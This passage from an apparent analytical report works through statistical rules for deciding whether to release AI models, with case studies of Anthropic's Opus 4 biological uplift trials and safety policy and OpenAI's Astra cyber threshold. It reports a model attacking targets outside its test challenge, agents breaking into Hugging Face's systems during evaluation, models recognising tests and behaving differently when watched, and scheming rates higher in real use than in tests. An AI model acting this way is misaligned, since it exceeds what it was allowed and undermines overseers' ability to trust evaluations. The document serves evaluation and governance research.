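Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

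The table shows, for an illustrative case, how many trials without a failure a developer would need under each decision rule. Suppose the harm from release is proportional to the failure rate, p, and the break-even failure rate, at which releasing and holding the model are equally good, is 0.001. The last column gives the chance that a model with a failure rate of 0.002 would complete the test without failing.

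| Rule | What must be below 0.001 | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with p = 0.002 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Expected utility, Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 500 | 37% |
| Expected utility, uniform prior | 1/(n + 2) | 999 | 14% |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint, about 1.5/n | 1,497 | 5% |
| Maximin | Upper bound, about 3/n | 2,995 | 0.2% |

Under the plug-in rule, one clean trial is enough to justify release. Maximin again depends on the upper end of the uncertainty set, which here runs from 0 to about 3/n, and minimax regret depends on its midpoint. Expected utility depends on the mean of p after the clean result, which in turn depends on the prior. A uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. A Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1, so a clean run lowers its mean faster.

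These numbers depend on the choice of confidence level and prior. With a 99% bound instead of a 95% one, the developer would need about 4,600 trials under maximin and 2,300 under minimax regret. The prior can matter even more. A developer that gives even odds to its model never failing, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, would release after only 30 clean trials, with most of its confidence coming from what it believed before the test.

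### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses instead of spreading belief over every value of p. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, supposes that a model is either unsafe, with failure rate p_u, or acceptable, with a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it from the unsafe model divided by the chance of seeing it from the acceptable one:

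likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

When a test finds nothing, the developer can update the odds that the model is unsafe by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if the model is unsafe divided by the probability of finding nothing if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means that it is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

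The developer then needs a threshold. Let the loss ratio be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. A developer that maximises expected utility releases if the new odds are no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most

1/(loss ratio × prior odds).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 0.01. Kaur assumes the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate and finds that the developer needs 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

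The number of trials needed is roughly ln(loss ratio × prior odds)/(p_u − p_s). It grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio, so raising that ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the middle figure by half, to about 13,800. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten. For catastrophic misuse, the rarity of the harm is therefore a bigger obstacle to testing than its severity.

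Kaur reviewed eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, an AdvBench run that finds nothing lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability falls only to 44%. Kaur concludes that such tests work well for common harms, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare ones.

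The largest of these sample sizes would make poor test plans, because nearly every acceptable model would fail at least once. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, Kaur's acceptable model fails on average once in 2,000 trials, so it has only a 1% chance of completing 9,204 trials without a failure. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe one, about 5,100 trials would be enough, and an acceptable model would have a 60% chance of no failures.

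A single failure can count in a model's favour. Suppose a failure rate of 1 in 100 is unsafe and half that rate is acceptable. In 520 trials, a model with the unsafe rate should fail about five times and one with the acceptable rate between two and three times, so seeing only one failure multiplies the odds that the model has the acceptable rate by nearly seven. For rarer harms, one failure is evidence of danger, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run would have been for safety.

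### Better trials instead of more

The formula also shows how a developer can learn more from fewer trials. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt to draw out harmful behaviour succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. A clean result from n attempts has the likelihood ratio

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. In Kaur's main example, where the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts that find nothing to reach the same ratio. Three failed campaigns by separate teams would bring the ratio below the 0.01 threshold.

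The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the attackers would break an acceptable model. If they would do so 85% of the time, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If they would break acceptable and dangerous models equally often, their failure is no evidence, however high their success rate. Kaur therefore criticises reports that give only an attack's success rate. Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

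All these calculations assume independent trials. An attacker who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. Test suites have a similar problem because they often contain many prompts written from the same template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as roughly 900 independent trials.

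Developers do not always report enough for readers to make this correction. Kaur's example is Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

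### Why measured danger is usually too low

Even thousands of independent trials don't establish a limit on what a model might do in situations unlike those tested. Astra never attacked the decoy, but OpenAI reports that it did attack targets outside the challenge in a different simulation, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a hard hacking challenge appeared to come with internet access. According to OpenAI, this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

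*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind concluding that a model is safe because it failed a test task. They are that testers have thought of every important way the model could do harm, that a model that can't do the test task can't do the real one, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts.

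If the last assumption fails, the measured level of danger will be too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out by how much in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, y, from mild to severe, and testers report the highest level that the AI model has shown. The basic version of their analysis has no false alarms, so the reported level can't exceed the true level, but it can be too low because tests can miss abilities.

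Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, which is the rate at which they detect abilities per unit of the scale, and suppose it is the same at every level. The probability that they detect nothing in the top d units of the model's ability is e^(−kd). This is also the probability that the true level exceeds the measured one by more than d. Adding up these probabilities for every d from 0 to y gives the average gap:

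average gap = (1 − e^(−ky))/k

As y grows, the gap approaches 1/k. The bias, defined as the average measured level minus the true one, is this gap with a minus sign. (Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but their definition makes it negative.)

Now suppose a developer must act if a model passes a threshold y*. It will notice only if some test detects an ability between y* and the model's true level y, so the probability of detection is

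1 − e^(−k(y − y*)).

In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Suppose a model's true level is 6. If k is 0.5, the measured level is on average 1.9 below the true level, at 4.1, and testers have only a 39% chance of noticing that the model has passed the threshold. If k is 2, the average measured level is 5.5 and the chance is 86%.

A developer using the plug-in rule would treat the measured level as the true one and often release this model. It could correct the average error by adding 1/k to the measurement. For a 95% upper bound it should add about 3/k, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, as in the rule of three. With k at 2, a developer guarding against the worst case would hold any model measured above 3.5. With k at 0.5, it would have to add 6, which would put every model above the threshold, so the tests could not clear any model.

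Sensitivity may also fall for the most severe abilities if testers have not had the time or money to build tests for them. In the example with k at 0.5, testers have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have passed the threshold, even once models reach level 10. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to about 40%.

Applying the correction requires knowing k. Bova and colleagues discuss some real evaluations but say that their sensitivity is hard to infer, and they do not attempt a full case study. Testing a model known to have the ability, as Kaur suggests, would help, provided that the new model is no better at hiding its abilities.

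### If the model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose, as an illustration, that it recognises a share w of the trials and never fails in those. In the other trials, and in real use, it fails at rate p. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − w)p, and the upper bound on p after n clean trials is about

3/((1 − w)n).

If the model recognises half the trials as tests, a developer using maximin with a break-even rate of 0.001 needs about 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the developer needs about 30,000. Testers can make up for this recognition with a larger sample as long as they have a credible upper limit below 1 on w, the share of trials the model recognises.

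If the model recognises every trial as a test and behaves safely, its failure rate in the test is zero whatever the value of p. Even a million clean trials then rule out no value of p, and the uncertainty set remains 0 to 1. More trials would reduce sampling error, but they cannot solve this identification problem.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about average scores. One model might always misbehave in one kind of situation and never in another, while a second misbehaves half the time in both. If testers mix the two kinds equally and report only the average, both models score 50%, however many runs there are. To tell the models apart, testers must compare how each behaves in situations that look like tests and in situations that look like ordinary use. A difference between the two can reverse a decision. In the paper's worked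 example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the limit of 10%, but in 25% of real uses.

A small suspicion that a model recognises tests can outweigh a large clean test. Suppose the developer starts with a 1% belief that its model recognises every test and would fail in 20% of real uses. This possibility alone adds 0.002 to the mean failure rate, twice the break-even rate in the example. Clean trials strengthen the suspicion, because such a model always passes, while a consistent model, which behaves the same in tests and in use, may fail. After 1,000 clean trials, the 1% rises to 91% if the developer had a uniform prior on a consistent model's failure rate. It rises to only 2% if the developer had given a 50% chance that a consistent model never fails. In both cases, the developer releases the model under the plug-in rule and withholds it under expected utility. Under maximin and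 minimax regret, it also withholds the model unless it has evidence that rejects the possibility.

Models now recognise tests often enough to affect what one can conclude from a test that finds nothing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs that Claude recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

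OpenAI's system card also describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one condition, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate. But Astra's reasoning included the possibility of being in a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

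Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. Recognising a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

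Testers can try to measure the effect by making tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, with another AI model simulating the tools. A judge model, asked to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated, chose the simulated one 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.8% of the original records, which came from several models.

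Astra received 53% fewer serious warnings than its predecessor in this simulation. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so recognition that the models mentioned probably doesn't explain the improvement, though unmentioned recognition could. Training may also have removed particular bad behaviours without removing their cause. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, made this criticism of near-zero failure rates like the one in the decoy test. OpenAI replies in part that it didn't build training tasks to target that test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

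Developers could also train a model to show its full ability before testing it. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for skills that humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It would not work for superhuman abilities, because nobody could provide examples to train on.

### Choosing the test and the decision together

So far, the developer has decided what to do after seeing a clean result. If it instead follows Wald and plans before collecting data, it can choose the size of the test together with the decision rule.

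A test worth planning needs more trials than the minimum that would justify release. With a uniform prior and a break-even rate of 0.001, 999 clean trials are just enough to justify release. But planning a test of that size, and holding after any failure, adds almost no expected value, because the developer holds if the model fails and releasing is barely better than holding if it passes. Under expected utility, the best size for such a plan is about 2,000 trials, or 1,500 with a Jeffreys prior, ignoring the cost of testing.

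Under minimax regret, by contrast, a developer that considers every possible failure rate before testing, and commits to withholding the model after any failure, does best with about 870 trials instead of 1,497. A longer test would catch more unsafe models, but it would also reject more models that are safe enough to release but happen to fail once. Under maximin, a developer that considers every possible failure rate would still never release.

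The developer can do better still by allowing some failures. Each plan in this illustrative table has a 5% chance of releasing a model at the break-even rate:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of releasing a model that fails once in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

With the longer tests, the developer holds back far fewer good models without releasing more bad ones. Whether this justifies the extra trials depends on what they cost and how much the delay matters.

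These figures hold only if the developer settles the plan before testing. Suppose it intends to run 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742, hoping to see no more. Under either plan alone, it would release a model at the break-even rate 5% of the time, but switching between them raises the figure to 7.6%. Testers can allow for an extension if they plan for it from the start. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register the harms they will test for, the failure rates they want to detect, how they will choose the trials and how they will decide.

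By planning ahead, a developer can also see when a bigger test would waste money. A dangerous model that recognises every trial would be released under any plan that allows release after a clean run, whether the run has 1,000 trials or 1 million. If the developer can't rule out that its model recognises every trial, it would learn more by spending the money on tests that are harder to recognise.

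## Biological uplift tests and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it didn't know whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. Some tests suggested that the model might have crossed it, while others suggested that it had not. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was the company's first model deployed under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

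Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), models below a capability threshold needed only the company's standard protections, ASL-2. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff had to show through threat analysis, tests and forecasts that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had passed it.

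### The uplift trial

The test closest to the real threat was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's success at a harmful task. According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

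The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Opus 4 therefore multiplied the average score by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below 2.8, so Anthropic would have treated them alike under the plug-in rule. Instead, it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, because the result for Opus 4 was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

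The spread in the scores may help to explain the difference. The table gives rough 90% intervals for the uplift under three readings of the ± figures, assuming nine people per group and a bell curve for the logarithm of the uplift:

| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation among participants | 1.86 to 3.44 | 1.24 to 2.34 |
| A 95% margin of error for the average | 1.58 to 4.05 | 1.04 to 2.77 |
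| The standard error of the average | 1.01 to 6.35 | 0.65 to 4.43 |

The upper end of the range is above 2.8 in every row for Opus 4, but below 2.8 in the first two rows for Sonnet 4. One would therefore expect these two decisions from a company that looks at the upper end, although Anthropic also relied on other tests and may not have made any such calculation.

The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but found that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

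The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

### A test on the upper end

Suppose the uncertainty set for a model's uplift runs from ℓ to u, and the threshold is t. Staff can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold if u < t, and can establish that it has if ℓ > t. If t lies between ℓ and u, they can do neither. Anthropic's policy treated this last case as if the model had crossed the threshold, so the decision depended only on u, as it does under maximin.

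Under maximin, a developer that could only release Opus 4 or hold it back would have held it back. Anthropic could also release it with added safeguards, and it used the upper end of the estimated danger to decide whether to add them. Holding the model back was the fallback, because the policy also required staff to show that the safeguards worked and to restrict deployment if they could not.

The policy also did not set a confidence level. It refers only to being unable to rule out a risk "to our satisfaction", so two executives applying it to the same trial could reasonably have disagreed about Opus 4.

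The decision was also provisional. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* said the company might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This reduced the downside of caution, because a company can remove a filter later but can't take back dangerous help that the model has already given.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Writing a plan for a weapon is much easier than making one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble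 building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. They included Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had been unsure about.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the language-model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18.

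So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further on average, with a higher share reaching each of the 22 steps the researchers tracked except one.

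Hong and colleagues warn against using these figures as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Skilled users might have gained more. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

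The gap between these results is an identification problem. Recruiting more people to write plans would shrink the ± 13%, but it wouldn't show how often a better plan leads to success in a laboratory. Anthropic said in the system card that it was unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

### What the rules make of the laboratory result

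The laboratory intervals include both no effect and a large one, so the choice of rule matters. Suppose, as an illustration, that harm is proportional to the number of novices who succeed, and that stronger safeguards are worth their cost if a model multiplies that number by more than 1.5. Each rule compares a different figure with 1.5:

| Result | Plug-in: estimate | Expected utility: mean | Minimax regret: midpoint | Maximin: upper end |
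|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 2.62 |
| Typical task, pooled | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 2.62 |

The mean for the core tasks assumes a uniform prior for each group's success rate. Under the plug-in rule or expected utility, the developer doesn't add safeguards in either row. Under maximin, it adds them in both rows, and under minimax regret, only in the second.

The two intervals have the same upper end, so the minimax regret choice changes only because the lower end rises from 0.24 to 0.74. In the first row, the developer skips the safeguards partly because the model might make novices about a quarter as likely to succeed. This is a poor reason, since an attacker could stop using a model that didn't help. If the developer excludes ratios below 1, the midpoint is 1.81 in both rows and the developer adds the safeguards. Anyone applying minimax regret to an uplift trial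 should probably make this correction first.

### When safeguards are worth adding

Suppose safeguards cost k and remove a share e of the expected harm. In the notation of the earlier release example, the payoffs are:

release without safeguards: B − θL

release with safeguards: B − k − (1 − e)θL

hold: 0

Subtracting the first payoff from the second leaves eθL − k. If the developer is going to release the model, it should therefore add safeguards when

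e × θ × L > k.

The benefit of release, B, has dropped out, so the developer can make this choice without estimating it. It still needs B to decide whether to release at all. Releasing with safeguards is better than holding when

θ < (B − k)/((1 − e)L).

Together, the two conditions define a range of θ in which releasing with safeguards is the best option. If the whole uncertainty set lies inside that range, the four rules must agree.

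In the earlier example, B was $1 billion, L was $1 trillion, the estimate of θ was 0.0005 and the factor-5 interval ran from 0.0001 to 0.0025. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and remove 90% of the harm. The band then runs from about 0.00006 to 0.0095, which includes the whole interval. If they cost $400 million and remove only 60%, the band shrinks to between 0.00067 and 0.0015, and the rules disagree again:

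| Safeguards available | Plug-in | Expected utility | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Cost $50 million, remove 90% | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards |
| Cost $400 million, remove 60% | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold |

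The band exists only if k < eB, which means the safeguards must reduce the benefit by a smaller share than they reduce the harm.

The safeguards on Opus 4 seem to have been a fairly small burden. They consist mainly of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added only "moderate compute overhead" and might sometimes block legitimate questions. ASL-3 also requires stronger security against theft of the model, which the company expected to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Anthropic (2026) said in its February announcement of a new policy that it had been able to put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs".

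Anthropic published no figure for e, which matters more under the cautious rules. If the safeguards cost $50 million, a developer using maximin on the factor-5 interval releases the model only if the safeguards remove at least 62% of the harm. The developer withholds the model if it can't rule out that attackers will find an easy way around them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one attempt to learn more. The company built an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with programmes that paid outsiders to do the same. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders. The system helps staff repair weaknesses, but it doesn't measure e, which also depends on how many attackers would find the weaknesses that remain.

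### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic resolved its decision about Opus 4 by adding safeguards, but it still couldn't tell whether its models were dangerous. In the February 2026 announcement, it said biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likewise finds that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area.

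Slower studies did not resolve the doubt. Anthropic said that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. For example, Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

In the notation above, the zone of ambiguity is the case where t lies between ℓ and u. Anthropic's default in that case was to add safeguards. A government that regulates only after someone has established a danger would do nothing on the same evidence. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

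### From acceptable risk to risks that benefits justify

Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one reason for version 3 of its policy. It also cited a political climate opposed to regulation, and the possibility that one company could not build the safeguards at higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND describes the strictest security standard in its report as "currently not possible".

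Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. Version 3 replaced this aim with measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic still plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For new types that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to succeed. For these new types, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

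The recommended "strong argument" is another upper-end test, because a developer can't meet it without ruling out a serious increase in risk. But Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally. It bases its own decisions on the "risk-benefit determination" that its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires in each risk report.

This resembles expected utility, but the policy does not require probabilities, a common scale for benefits and harms, or a method for handling a wide range of estimates. Executives could compare the benefits with the most likely harm, the average harm or the worst plausible harm. The policy requires a report on the risk that remains after safeguards, so readers may be able to work out afterwards which comparison the executives made.

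Later revisions changed some of the details. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 in April made clear that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Another revision that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons. In July, it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to completely unredacted reports and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees.

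GovAI, a research organisation, criticised version 3 because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But its researchers thought the old policy had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger burdensome safeguards or a pause. On balance, they preferred that the company state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it might break.

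### If a rival will release anyway

Anthropic's main justification for version 3 was competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

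Suppose a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model and a second release would add no risk. Holding then has a payoff of −θL, because the catastrophe is just as likely and the developer gives up the benefit. Releasing has a payoff of B − θL. Releasing is better by B for every value of θ, so it dominates holding and the developer releases under all four rules.

The rules diverge if the developer isn't sure what the rival will do. Take the factor-10 interval from the earlier example, which runs from 0.00005 to 0.005. The table gives payoffs in billions of dollars at the upper end of the interval and each action's largest regret over the whole interval:

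| Action | Rival releases | Rival holds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Hold | −5 | 0 | −5 | 1 |

A developer using maximin would withhold this model if it had no rival, but it releases the model when a rival might release too, because in the worst case the rival does and holding back doesn't help. Maximin ignores probabilities, so the developer releases even if it thinks the rival has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing. Under minimax regret, it still withholds the model. Under expected utility, it releases if the rival's chance of releasing is above about 25%. Maximin is therefore the least cautious of the three rules here. A disaster that no option could prevent similarly distorted the planning decisions that Anderson and Zachary studied.

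One objection is that a second release usually does add risk, because attackers could try both models, and a request that one refuses might get past the other's safeguards. Suppose the rival is certain to release and the developer's own release adds a share m of the original risk θ. Releasing is better than holding when mθ < c, where c is the break-even risk of 0.001. With the factor-5 interval, a developer using maximin releases only if m is below 0.4, and one using minimax regret only if m is below about 0.77. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out danger should apply the same standard to m. If it can't rule out that its release would add as much risk as the rival's, then under maximin the argument from competition doesn't justify releasing.

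Treating the rival's choice as fixed is also questionable. Suppose two developers face the payoffs in the table, each counts the whole loss as its own, and θ is known to be 0.005. Each prefers to do whatever the other does, so both could end up releasing only because each expected the other to. Both would be better off if they could credibly promise to hold as long as the other did. If each developer counted only a tenth of the loss as its own, it would gain $0.5 billion by releasing even when the other held, and promises would not be enough. GovAI argues that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

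Anthropic makes some promises of this kind in version 3.4 of its policy. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate the work of large research teams, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay its own model until it meets a comparable standard. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the argument for releasing is strongest, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

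A company can also use this argument as an excuse. GovAI warned that the old footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. The current policy allows arguments about marginal risk, which compare a model's danger with the danger that rivals' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. These rules make the excuse harder to use, but Anthropic still writes the analysis itself.

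Even if a rival will release eventually, holding back can give people time to prepare defences and may influence what others do. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the probability of disaster depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

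On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company was already planning a policy on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). Not all of its rivals had agreed to stop, so Anthropic evidently did not think that competition always justifies a release.

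## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical cyber threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out that a new model, Astra, had crossed a capability threshold for hacking. Anthropic had faced the same doubt about biological weapons and had responded mainly by adding safeguards. OpenAI also delayed its model while it gathered more evidence, which raises the question of how much a developer should give up to learn more before it decides.

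### From August to November

OpenAI was already slowing down its training before it had Astra's results. AI agents it was testing on a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to tighten security (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

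Astra took no part in that attack. But on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing of safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed its own model because of hacking risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI also said it would eventually release Astra, so it was deciding when and how to release the model rather than whether to.

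OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, was still on hold on August 18. The company restarted it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

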